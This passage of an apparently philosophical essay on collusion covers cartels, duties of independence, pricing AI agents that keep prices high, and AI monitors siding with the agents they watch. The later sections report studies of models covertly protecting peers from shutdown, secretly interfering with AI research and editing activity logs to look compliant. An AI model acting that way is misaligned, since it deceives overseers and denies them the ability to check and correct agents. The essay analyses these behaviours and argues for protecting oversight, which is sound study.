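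However, subversion doesn't explain why buyers in particular are entitled to complain. Philosophers call a wrong "directed" when it has a particular victim, who is then the one entitled to complain of it. Theft and deception are directed at buyers, but subverting the market wrongs the public in general, including people who have never bought the product.

None of these accounts would excuse a cartel that gave its profits to charity, but American judges have been less sure. For decades the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to give financial aid only according to need, and compared what they offered students whom more than one of them had admitted. This stopped them from bidding for the best applicants and, they said, left more aid for poor ones. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court told the trial judge to take MIT's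 social aims more seriously. The aims were good, but students who lost scholarships paid for them without being asked.

### The licence to compete

We don't usually expect a firm to apologise for undercutting its rival, though in most of life it would be wrong to take away someone's income on purpose. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath explains the difference by separating what happens inside a firm from what happens in the market. Colleagues ought to cooperate, but competitors may treat one another as adversaries because the checks in a competitive market make this safe and useful for other people. Similarly, boxers may hit each other, but only in the ring and under the rules.

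Heath develops this into what he calls the market failures approach. In a review of Heath's 2014 book, the philosopher Jason Brennan calls it "perhaps the only good general theory of business ethics". Under ideal conditions, competitive markets produce results that are Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Heath thinks seeking profit is acceptable because it helps bring about such results. Managers therefore must not create or exploit market failures, for instance by selling shoddy goods to buyers who can't tell.

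The two firms are allowed to ignore each other's losses and charge whatever buyers will pay because competition brings the price down to 20. If they agree on 60, they still charge whatever buyers will pay, but they have removed the competition that justified it. Pendergraft (2022), in *Game Theory*, introduces Heath's approach by modelling competition between firms as a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would like to escape the dilemma, but their permission to compete depends on staying in it. The Business Ethics Blog applies the same idea to three large phone companies that wanted to keep Verizon out of the market. The companies could ethically try to put a rival out of business by being more efficient, but not try to limit competition.

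This explains what buyers can complain of without assuming that they own the extra 40. But it may also apply to sellers who have made no agreement with anyone. The only pharmacy in a remote town has no competition either, so it too seems to lack a licence to charge whatever patients will pay.

In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath's approach permits significant harms even under perfect competition, and that in real markets it requires either too much or too little of managers. Judging cartels by efficiency can also be awkward. When polluting factories form a cartel and raise prices, they produce less and so pollute less, which may be more efficient than competing. If efficiency is all that justifies competition, Heath has little ground for objecting to them.

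### Contests that set people against each other

A contest can serve outsiders and still be bad for the people in it. Hussain argues in *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020) that institutions can mistreat people by setting them against each other, and that the usual principles of liberty and equality don't capture this kind of mistreatment. It weakens part of what we call community. Young (2022), in *Does Our Academic System Unnecessarily Pit People Against Each Other?*, illustrates the worry with two students in the same class who want the same place at a graduate school. Each is better off if the other gets a lower grade, so it is hard for them to cheer each other on.

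In 2012 some students at Johns Hopkins University ended a contest like this by agreement. Their computing lecturer, Peter Fröhlich, gave the top scorer full marks and scaled everyone else's grade to match. The students realised that if nobody took the final exam, zero would be the top score. They all stayed outside the room, watching to make sure nobody went in. Fröhlich gave them all an A and later changed the rule.

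Hussain's argument gives these students some excuse, but companies very little. Two firms have no friendship for competition to spoil, and neither do their pricing software agents, as far as anyone knows. The firms' workers have a better case, especially if they will lose their homes when their employer loses to a competitor. Stephan's 2007 survey included a case of three factories in a poor region that fixed prices to avoid closing. Only 23% of respondents would have exempted them from the law, while 49% would not.

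If losing a contest harms people too much, the better remedy is usually to make losing less harmful, for example with unemployment benefits. The factories' cartel instead makes their customers pay for the jobs. Hussain's worry is a reason to have fewer or gentler contests, but it doesn't entitle the contestants to end one secretly while outsiders still rely on it.

### A duty to decide separately

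Anyone who read the Johns Hopkins grades as evidence of skill was relying on the students to take the exam separately. A duty of independence requires people in a particular role to decide separately from certain others because someone relies on them to do so. Breaching that duty wrongs whoever the separation was meant to protect, even if that person loses nothing.

Suppose a council asks for sealed bids to mend a school roof. Two builders discuss the job first, then bid 100 and 105, just as they would have without talking. The council pays no more than it would have. But it asked for separate bids so that it could trust the lower one, and the builders have taken away its reason to trust it. The council could have invited them to bid jointly, and then their conversation would have wronged no one. This suggests that we can identify the wronged party by asking who could have given permission.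 It also shows what is wrong with the announced cartel, whose members inform their customers without asking for their consent.

Exam candidates owe the duty to work separately mainly to people outside the exam room. If two future doctors swap answers, they wrong the patients and hospitals that rely on the result, even if both would have passed alone. They may study together beforehand, because the duty covers only the exam. Patients can't be there to permit or forbid collaboration, so the examiners do it for them.

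The duty can apply even to parties who have no reason to compete, such as two referees reviewing a paper for a journal editor. Suppose each would wrongly approve a flawed paper one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will approve it one time in 25, but if one copies the other, both will approve it one time in five. The referee who copies wrongs the editor even when the paper turns out to be sound, because the editor thinks there are two opinions when there is only one. Monitors that watch AI agents can owe their overseers a similar duty.

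Someone who loses nothing may still have a complaint. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who lets himself into your house, naps in your bed on his own sheets, and leaves no trace. Most people think he has wronged you, though it would be odd to demand much compensation. The failed cartel is similar, and many people would punish it. In Stephan's 2007 survey, 56% of those asked wanted to punish price-fixing even if prices had not gone up, and 24% wanted to punish it only if they had. He did not ask respondents who thought price-fixing harmless.

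The public is more forgiving when the arrangement is useful. Stephan also asked about ice-cream sellers at a seaside resort who agree to park far apart. This lets the sellers charge more, but tourists don't have to walk as far. Of those asked, 43% thought this good for customers and 26% thought it bad. On the duty account, the arrangement is harmless if tourists never relied on the sellers to choose their spots separately. The answers also fit the simpler explanation that people judge coordination by its results.

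A duty to stay separate needs a purpose that can be justified to the people it binds. If an employer makes workers bargain one by one so that it can pay them less, they don't wrong it by joining a union, even though it relies on their separation. Heath gives such a justification for firms, which are allowed to pursue profit in exchange for competing.

Cornell argues in *Competition Wrongs* that people in a market can wrong one another without violating a prior right. A baker has no right to her customers, for instance, but a competitor who lies about her flour still wrongs her. If Cornell is correct, buyers who claim that a cartel wronged them don't need a prior right to independent prices. They need to show only that the firms were supposed to decide separately for the buyers' sake.

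European competition law contains something close to this duty. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice said that each firm must determine its own policy independently, although it may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), which concerned a meeting of mobile phone operators about what they paid their dealers, the Court held that a single meeting could be enough for an infringement, even without a direct link to the prices consumers paid.

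### Who breaks the duty when the agents are machines

The buyers in the market with two pricing agents rely on the rival firms to set their prices separately. Under *Suiker Unie*, each firm's agent may read the other's public prices and respond to them, but a private message proposing a price of 60 would breach the duty to set prices separately. Tacit coordination is harder to classify, because an agent that raises its price and waits for the other to follow is both adapting to its competitor and making a kind of offer.

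Two agents that charge the same price only because they run on the same model are like two journal referees who make the same mistake because they studied under the same professor. The referees haven't breached a duty by agreeing, but an editor who wants a second opinion would do better to choose someone with different training. Buyers can't make a similar choice because the firms choose the models.

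Having a duty probably requires being able to understand it and answer for breaking it, and people disagree about whether any AI agent can. If AI agents can't hold duties, they can't breach them, but the firm using them still can. It owes its buyers a price that it sets separately from its rivals, and it can't escape this duty by leaving the price to software, just as a student who sends a friend to sit an exam is still responsible if the friend copies.

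The Court of Justice considered a human version of this problem in *VM Remonts* (2016). Several companies had bid to supply food to schools in the Latvian city of Jūrmala, and an outside contractor had used one company's bid to prepare the others. The Court held that a company could be liable for what such a contractor did if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of its competitors' plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

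A firm that deploys a pricing agent could reasonably have the same responsibility. In experiments, language models have kept prices high without exchanging messages, so a firm that tells such a model to maximise long-run profit can hardly call that result unforeseeable. The firm should test the agent against likely competitors, forbid it to discuss prices with them, and check what it does. It can take these steps whether or not the agent can have duties of its own. A supplier that serves both firms is in the contractor's position, and would share the blame if it designed its agents to maximise the firms' combined profit.

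A careful firm's agent may pass every reasonable test and then learn to hold the price at 60 with a rival's agent. Buyers then lose 2,400 a day before anyone has breached a duty. The firms start to wrong the buyers when they discover the coordination, or should have discovered it, and leave the agents running. Until then, the buyers' best claim is to recover the 1,600 a day they overpaid, since the firms have done nothing to earn it.

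## Overseers, and monitors that side with the agents they watch

A firm that uses a pricing agent has to check what the agent does, but nobody has time to read everything a busy agent writes, so some firms have a second AI agent watch the first. If the two side with each other, they may deceive their overseer, the person or body entitled to check, correct or stop an agent. Overseers are rarely customers and may not lose any money, so the arguments for protecting buyers don't obviously apply to them.

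### An owner, an inspector and a worker

Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). Earlier models of employment mostly had a principal, who owns the business, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. Tirole added a supervisor, who has time to watch the agent and sometimes finds evidence of how hard the task is. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't fake it. The agent is glad to have the supervisor confirm that a hard task is hard. But when the task is easy, the agent would like to pass it off as hard and work slowly, and so has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide the evidence.

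Suppose an owner hires a worker to waterproof a roof and an inspector to check the job. The worker can save 20 by skimping, but the resulting leaks will cost the owner 100. If the inspector reports the skimping, the worker has to do the job properly and loses what he saved, so he offers the inspector 10 to say nothing. The table compares the results with a job done properly the first time.

| | Inspector reports | Inspector takes 10 and keeps quiet |
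|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0 | +10 |
| Inspector | 0 | +10 |
| Owner | 0 | −100 |
| Total | 0 | −80 |

If the owner offers the inspector a reward of 15 for reporting, the worker can still offer 17 for silence, which leaves him 3 of the 20 he saved and gives the inspector 2 more than the reward. If the reward is 21, he would have to pay more than he saved to outbid it. The reward has to exceed the worker's saving, not the owner's loss, so the owner can prevent a loss of 100 by promising 21. She will rarely have to pay it, since a worker who expects to be reported gains nothing by skimping.

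Economists call a contract collusion-proof if the supervisor and the agent can't both gain from a side deal. Tirole showed that the principal in his model loses nothing by considering only contracts of this kind, because she can pay the other two whatever they would get from a side deal, on better terms. In the example, she could give each of them 10 for a properly finished roof. They would be as well off as with the bribe, and she would lose 20 instead of 100.

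Preventing collusion still costs something in Tirole's full model, because some tasks really are easy and the principal has to pay the supervisor for admitting it. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models organisations whose members evaluate one another. It leaves out collusion but suggests a similar condition for including it, which is that an evaluator's incentives must outweigh the largest bribe the people she evaluates could offer.

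### Side deals that survive a reward

The inspector can also take a bribe not to inspect at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor saw from a deal not to look. Suppose an inspection takes effort worth 2 to the inspector and detects skimping half the time. If he earns a reward of 21 for catching it, he gains 10.5 minus 2, or 8.5, on average from inspecting a worker who skimps. The inspection costs the worker 10 on average, because half the time he loses his 20. Both therefore gain if the worker pays the inspector 9 not to inspect.

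The owner would have to raise the reward above 24 to prevent this, but the reward of 21 would be enough if inspecting cost the inspector less than 0.5. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that a principal can ignore deals to stop looking when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

Colluders may also have trouble agreeing with each other. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, work out which contracts are collusion-proof when the colluders can talk but have private information. For example, suppose half the workers save 20 by skimping and half save 12, and the inspector can't tell which is which. The owner offers a reward of 6, and workers pay for silence whenever they don't lose by it.

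If the inspector asks every worker for 12, they all pay. If he asks for 20, half of them pay and he reports the other half for the reward, so he averages 13 per worker. He will therefore ask for 20 and report workers who would have paid him 12. If he knew how much each worker saved, the owner would need to offer a reward above 12 to get those reports. Because he doesn't know, a smaller reward is enough, though the workers who save 20 still buy his silence.

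Rewards are more dangerous when the inspector can't prove what he reports. Economists call such reports soft information. If the owner pays 21 for an unsupported accusation, the inspector can accuse honest workers, or threaten to. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that supervision is still valuable when information is soft, as long as the colluders keep some information from each other.

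Che, Huang and Zhang (2018), in *Supervisory Efficiency, Collusion, and Contract Design*, find that when a supervisor is often mistaken, the owner may do better to tolerate some collusion, because it can correct wrong reports. For example, a worker who has done a good job might pay a mistaken inspector to withdraw a complaint, and the owner would then get an accurate report.

### When the inspector is an AI

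An AI monitor may earn nothing and have nothing to spend, so a reward of 21 gives it no reason to report. Its developer can train it by scoring honest reports highly, but that is more like educating an inspector than paying him, and it may not have the intended effect. Punishment has a further problem, as Idowu and colleagues point out, because a developer can copy a penalised agent or alter it slightly and put it back to work, and nobody has settled when the altered version counts as a different agent.

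The worker may not need to bribe the monitor either. An unrewarded human inspector gets nothing whether he reports or keeps quiet, so a little sympathy for the worker could be enough to silence him. Idowu and colleagues mention research on regulators who deal with an industry for so long that they adopt its way of thinking without noticing. Such a regulator may let companies off while believing she is being fair. Some agencies rotate their staff for this reason.

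Such cases don't fit a definition of collusion that requires every colluder to gain. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* uses a definition that suits them better, in which an agent colludes when it departs from its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents, so a monitor can collude without gaining anything. But this definition also gives great authority to whoever assigns the roles.

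A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches can fail even if the two never interact. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and an unrelated monitor would catch 90 of them. If 40 of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that a same-model monitor shares, that monitor will miss all 40 and about 6 of the other 60, leaving the overseer with about 46 undetected mistakes instead of 10. Language models may also favour their own work when evaluating it, and the same article finds that this self-preference can be hard to eliminate.

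If a monitor and the agent it watches learned the same mistake from the same source, they haven't colluded, but the overseer still gets a report that finds nothing wrong with bad work. If she knew the risk and chose the monitor anyway, much of the responsibility is hers.

Bribes and rewards can explain when a monitor will side with the agent it watches, but not why the overseer's loss should count. The size of the loss doesn't explain that either. If skimping on a roof saved the worker 100 and cost the owner only 20, the owner could still complain that she had paid for a proper roof and a truthful report.

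### Overseers who own or commission the work

The simplest reason to count the overseer's loss is that the work is being done for her. She owns the roof or hired the people mending it, and the inspector took the job on the understanding that he would tell her the truth.

English law protects the employer in this relationship even when the employer can't show any loss. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a group of investors bought a hotel in Monte Carlo for 211.5 million euros, and a consultancy negotiated for them. The consultancy hadn't properly disclosed to the investors that the seller had agreed to pay it 10 million euros. The UK Supreme Court held that the consultancy held this money on trust for the investors. Under the same rule, the owner in the example could claim the inspector's 10 even if the roof never leaked or the bribe happened to correct a mistaken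 report.

This account also explains why the owner can give the inspector permission to keep quiet. If she is short of money and tells both men that a cheap job will do, they don't wrong her by doing one. The account works well for many AI agents too. If someone has one agent write a program and another test it, they are entitled to hear about the failed tests, whatever the two agents have agreed.

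However, commissioning work doesn't always give someone a claim to honest reports about it. Suppose a gang leader hires a man to count stolen cash, and the counter and one of the thieves secretly keep some of it. The leader loses money, but he has no claim to an honest count because the money was never his. Considering only the owner's interests can also leave out the people who most need the inspection. A landlord who agrees to faulty wiring to save money has no complaint when the inspector passes it, but his tenants do.

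### Overseers who act for the public

The tenants' complaint suggests that overseers should also count because many of them act on other people's behalf. If a city inspector takes money to pass the faulty wiring, the head of the inspection office loses nothing, but she is still entitled to an honest report because the tenants rely on her to get one. Unlike the owner of the roof, she can't waive the inspection as a favour to a friend, because it protects the tenants.

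A company chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor also has a duty to the public. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US tax authority wanted to see papers from an accounting firm's audit of the oil company Amerada Hess. The firm argued that the papers should be confidential, as a lawyer's would be. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an independent auditor has a "public watchdog" function and owes its ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. If an auditor and a company's managers agree to hide a loss, they therefore wrong investors.

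An overseer who acts for others can lose her claim to authority by betraying them. John Locke made a similar argument about governments in the *Second Treatise* (1689), where he wrote that people give rulers power in trust, and that rulers forfeit this power if they use it against the people. The principle is attractive, but someone has to decide when an overseer has broken the trust. If the agents decide, they will be subject to oversight only as long as they approve of their overseers.

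OpenAI has a related reason for not leaving such decisions to its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow instructions in an order of authority, with fixed rules at the top and developers' instructions above users'. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people.

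That worry is fair, but it also applies to the fixed rules. The public didn't elect OpenAI or Anthropic, and the people who check their models work for businesses that need to sell those models. The companies can claim to act for the public most convincingly when laws, courts or independent inspectors can hold them to it. Otherwise their claim depends mainly on having built and deployed the models, which is a kind of ownership.

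### Checking an agent whose values nobody can verify

Another argument for oversight is that even a well-intentioned overseer can't look inside a model and confirm that its values are good. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Until people can tell such a model from a trustworthy one, they have reason to protect the tools they use to notice and correct mistakes. Agents that disable those tools do something wrong even if they happen to be right about the matter at hand.

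Suppose that AI agents hide something from their overseers on 100 occasions, each time believing they are justified. They are right 95 times and do 1 unit of good each time. The other 5 times they are wrong, and each time they do 100 units of harm that an informed overseer would have prevented. The total is 95 units of good and 500 of harm. With benefits and harms of this size, agents should be free to decide for themselves when to hide things only if they are wrong less than about 1% of the time, and an overseer who can't verify their values can't be confident of that.

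Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a related result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a person can switch off a robot that is unsure what the person wants. If the person's decisions reliably reflect what they want, the robot does at least as well by leaving the switch alone as by disabling it. The robot has less reason to defer if the person makes many mistakes. It has no reason to defer if it is already certain what the person wants, which is most dangerous when it is wrong.

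One objection is that nobody can verify a person's values either, yet we trust new employees with money and some confidential information. But employees have references, can go to prison, and usually work in one place at a time. An error in a widely used model may appear in thousands of workplaces at once, and the model may have no career or liberty to lose. Overseers can be dishonest too, which is a good reason to check them, but not to exempt the agents from checks.

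The argument from unverified values also isn't enough to establish who the rightful overseer is. A thief who steals a copy of a model can't verify its values either, and we wouldn't say that the model owes him honest reports. We still need a basis such as ownership or public authority for deciding who is entitled to check. Uncertainty about an agent's values explains why that entitlement should be so strong, and why it should cover agents that mean well.

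The case for this extra protection would weaken if people learned to verify an agent's values, or if agents built up a long and varied record of good judgement. The roof's owner would still be entitled to an honest report, as she is from human inspectors she trusts.

### The developers' written rules

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should treat oversight. Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* introduces a document describing the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. The announcement lists being "broadly safe" first among the aims and explains it as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". This covers undermining oversight with others as well as alone. The announcement also limits the aim to "the current phase of development", which fits a justification based on models' unverified values better than one based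 on ownership. The word "appropriate" allows that some mechanisms may not deserve a model's cooperation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific about agents that work together. A model that delegates work must ensure that every agent under it keeps to the same limits and will respect "any subsequent changes, including stop-work requests". Models also must not adopt goals of their own, such as "self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating compute". Protecting another agent from its overseer would presumably count as such a goal, unless an instruction called for it. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to these rules.

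The rules describe what OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for, and neither company claims that its models always comply. Because the overseers wrote the rules, a model's instructions can't by themselves show that its overseer deserves loyalty. A cartel could also write rules requiring its members' software to be loyal.

### A corrupt overseer

Suppose a purchasing manager oversees the agents that pay her company's suppliers. She has been paying her brother for goods that never arrive, and she tells the monitor that watches the agents to leave those payments out of its reports. A monitor that obeys her helps deceive her employer. If the monitor instead reports the payments to the directors, whom it also serves, she will lose her job. She can't reasonably call that collusion, because the money isn't hers and the directors are entitled to know where it went.

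The case is harder when the overseer has nobody above her. Suppose she owns the whole business and orders her agents to cheat its customers. The customers' money isn't hers, so she has no right to the agents' help in taking it. If she held a public office and used it to steal, she would have betrayed the people she was supposed to serve. The agents may refuse in either case, but it doesn't follow that they may do anything to stop her.

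OpenAI's rules forbid a model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism, unless its instructions call for it. A monitor that reports to its own overseer is doing its assigned job, which does not include contacting the police on its own initiative. After human review, OpenAI itself may refer some cases to the police, such as those involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

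This rule has a real drawback, because a report from the agents might have saved the cheated customers. Many countries protect human employees who make such reports. The argument for treating AI agents differently is that they often see only part of a situation, and other copies may repeat one copy's mistake. A false accusation can also ruin an innocent person. These are reasons for agents to be cautious about acting on their own initiative, but they don't entitle the dishonest owner to have her fraud kept secret. She would have no grounds to complain if the agents answered a court's questions truthfully.

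Concealment is hardest to condemn when the overseer is a tyrant. Suppose a secret police force takes over a charity's computers and orders the charity's AI agents to list the people it has sheltered. If the agents hide the list, they don't wrong the police, who have no right to it. But if agents hide things whenever they judge an overseer illegitimate, some will hide things from an honest overseer because they misjudged her or believed a lie about her. Agents that openly refuse to produce the list avoid much of that danger, although a convincing lie might better protect the people on it.

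We can therefore say that the police have no complaint without saying that developers should build agents that deceive people they think are tyrants. Whether a deception wrongs anyone depends on who is deceived, but developers also have to consider how often such agents will misjudge who is a tyrant.

### Refusing in the open

Two agents can act together against an overseer's wishes without hiding anything. Suppose a manager tells them to delete records that a court has ordered her company to keep. They discuss her instruction, agree that it is unlawful, and both tell her they won't carry it out. They have coordinated against her interests, and if their role is to do as she says, their discussion has also led them to depart from that role, but few people would say they had wronged her.

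She has no right to have the records deleted, whoever owns the company. The refusal also leaves her able to check and correct the agents, because she knows what they decided and why. She can replace them, switch them off or ask a lawyer whether they are mistaken. If the court's order covers different records, she can show it to the agents and they can delete the files. If they had pretended to delete them, she might not have discovered the misunderstanding for months.

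Under OpenAI's rules, a model should likewise say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then follow whatever other instructions it can. An open refusal of one order is easier to defend if the agents carry on with the rest of the job. The lawyers who boycotted Washington's courts were open about it, but they also used other people's urgent needs to get higher fees. If the agents that run a hospital's records all stopped work until the hospital promised never to replace them, their openness would hardly excuse them.

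Disclosing an unauthorised change does not make it a refusal either. Anthropic has found models that objected to AI research and secretly interfered with it, and models that made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. Disclosure at least lets the researchers repair the work. But if a model runs a different experiment from the one they asked for and explains the change, they have still lost the chance to decide, which they would have kept if the model had declined to run the experiment.

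Concealment is worse partly because it spoils the evidence the overseer would use to judge the agents. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules. Editing logs this way wrongs anyone who relies on them, even if the hidden conduct did no damage.

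### Hiding a colleague's mistake

Agents might also hide something for a reason that we would call kindness in a person. Suppose three agents keep a company's accounts, and one enters a bill of 1,000 as 10,000. The other two notice, correct the figure before anyone pays the bill, and leave the mistake out of their report so that the company won't replace the agent that made it. The company loses no money, and the accounts are accurate.

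The company may still have a complaint, because its managers use the reports to decide how much to trust each agent, and a report that leaves out mistakes makes an unreliable agent look reliable. In that respect the two agents have breached a duty of independence, since the company relies on them to judge their colleague's work impartially. If the same model also keeps the accounts of a thousand other companies, an honest report could lead its developer to fix the fault for all of them.

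Some omissions are acceptable. Editors routinely correct their colleagues' typing errors, and their manager wouldn't want a report of each one. The accounting agents, however, left out the mistake to prevent a decision that the company was entitled to make. If the company had told them to report only mistakes that reached a customer, they could have corrected the bill without reporting the mistake.

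Experiments suggest that the worry is realistic. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that most of the leading models in one study covertly protected other models from shutdown, while one openly refused to take part. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference in behaviour when the one at risk was a human employee facing dismissal. The behaviour may therefore come from something more general than loyalty among machines, such as a learned reluctance to get anyone into trouble.

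If a report is false, the agents' reason for it makes little difference to the overseer. The reason might affect how we judge the agents, and if a model has interests of its own, which is a separate question, its colleagues might have a good reason to want to spare it. But they could report the mistake, point out that they caught it in time, and openly ask the company to keep the agent. The company might refuse, but it would know about the mistake when it decided.

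Overseers can make honesty easier by not punishing every mistake. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own errors, to a confidential system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly, though it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents. Pilots can therefore protect a colleague by encouraging him to report the mistake, and other pilots can learn from the report.

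## Non-users: people outside the transaction

Many people who lose by coordination between AI agents have no dealings with those agents. A non-user is someone affected by a product or system that they neither buy nor use. Suppose drivers' navigation agents learn to avoid a traffic jam by sending cars down a quiet street. The drivers get home sooner, but the residents have to put up with the noise and fumes. The residents aren't customers, competitors or overseers, but few people would deny that they have reason to complain.

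### Losses through prices and direct losses

In *Kone*, the Austrian railways complained that they had paid more for lifts because of a cartel that their supplier hadn't joined. People suffer that kind of loss through the prices they pay. The residents of the quiet street lose directly, and would lose just as much if they never bought anything.

Economists usually worry more about direct losses than about losses through prices. What the railways overpaid was a gain for the company that sold them the lifts, but nobody gains the sleep that the residents lose. Losses through prices don't always cancel out, though, because high prices can also cause deadweight loss.

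There is a moral difference too. The third baker had no right to keep her customers, and a buyer usually has no right to yesterday's price. But people generally have a right not to have others damage their lungs, homes or computers, and they don't lose it by staying out of a market. A buyer can refuse a bad price if she can do without the product, but someone who lives beside a busy road has to breathe the air there.

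Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harms of this kind are reciprocal. In one of his examples, a London confectioner had used noisy machinery for years before a doctor built a consulting room against his wall. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, so we can't tell who is imposing on whom until we know what each was entitled to. Coase is right, but some entitlements are much more settled than others, such as a homeowner's right to lock the door against burglars.

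### When a cartel helps the neighbours

Suppose each unit the two pricing agents sell causes 30 in damage to people who live near the factories. The firms don't pay for the damage, so it doesn't affect their prices.

| | Agents compete | Agents coordinate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Profit of both firms | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
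| Damage to neighbours | 2,400 | 1,200 | −1,200 |
| Total surplus minus damage | 800 | 1,200 | +400 |

Coordination makes people 800 worse off in total if we ignore the neighbours, but 400 better off if we count them, because the firms produce half as much and do half the damage. The forty units they stop making were worth an average of 20 more than they cost to supply, so coordination makes people better off overall whenever each unit does more than 20 of damage.

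This is a problem for anyone who hopes to strengthen the case against collusion by adding the losses of non-users. But a cartel protects the neighbours poorly. They still suffer 1,200 of damage, and the firms would charge 60 whether a unit did 3 of damage or 300. A tax of 30 per unit would do better. Competing firms would then charge 50 and sell 50 units, and the total after damage would be 1,250. The tax would raise 1,500, exactly enough to compensate the neighbours, and buyers would have a surplus of 1,250 instead of the 800 they have under the cartel.

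The neighbours' gain doesn't remove the buyers' complaint either, because the buyers relied on the firms to set their prices separately. The neighbours do have a claim against the smoke. If the government refuses to tax it, they may be glad of the cartel, as people who live near an airport may be glad of a pilots' strike, but they have no right to have the firms overcharge somebody else.

### Carmakers and the people who breathe

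Coordination can also keep a product dirtier than it would otherwise be. Between June 2009 and October 2014, German carmakers held frequent technical meetings about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). Many diesel cars do this by injecting AdBlue, a fluid carried in a separate tank. The companies agreed on the size of the tanks, exchanged sensitive information, and avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

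In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group 875 million euros. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, this was the first time the Commission had punished an agreement on technical development alone, and the Commission reduced every company's fine by 20%.

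DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had denied consumers the chance to buy less polluting cars. This is true, but it leaves out the people with the most at stake. Nitrogen oxides harm everyone who breathes near a road, including people who have never owned a car. A buyer who cared only about himself might even have preferred a small tank, since it leaves more room for luggage. Under Vestager's reasoning, non-users are protected only if some buyers would have paid to spare them.

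The Commission objected to the carmakers agreeing on how little to do, but it accepted some of their engineers' other discussions. Reed Smith (2021), another law firm, reports that the Commission allowed a standard filler neck for AdBlue, talks about the fluid's quality, and joint work on dosing software. These either didn't affect competition or made the companies more efficient.

It is less clear that people who breathe the exhaust have a complaint about the agreement itself, rather than the pollution. Any of the companies could have decided on its own to do no better than the law required. Non-users might then have blamed lawmakers for a weak limit, but they could hardly have accused the company of collusion. Why should they be able to complain when several companies make the same choice together?

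Lawmakers learn what is possible partly from what rival companies do and say. In January 1969 the US government sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution-control devices. According to the complaint, they tried together in 1964 to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. The state then approved devices from outside manufacturers, and the carmakers managed to fit their own to 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing.

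If the allegation was correct, California's officials were like a council that asks for separate bids and gets coordinated ones. They relied on each company to say for itself what it could do, and they did so on behalf of everyone who breathed the air. A duty of independence can therefore protect non-users, even if they have never heard of the companies' promises.

But the courts gave them little standing. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a federal appeals court held that farmers whose crops had been damaged by smog could not claim antitrust damages, because they took no part in the market that the alleged conspiracy had restrained. Allowing them to sue might have allowed millions of others to sue too. The exclusion did not depend on how much the farmers lost or whether the carmakers wronged them.

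### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets ran into trouble with competition law for agreeing to improve a product. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty forbids agreements between firms that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in the market. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) points out that companies have to prove all of this themselves.

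In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace ordinary supermarket chicken with what they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. According to *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015), the birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would also have more hours of darkness, and farmers would take various environmental measures. Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so anyone who wanted the old, cheaper kind would have had trouble finding it.

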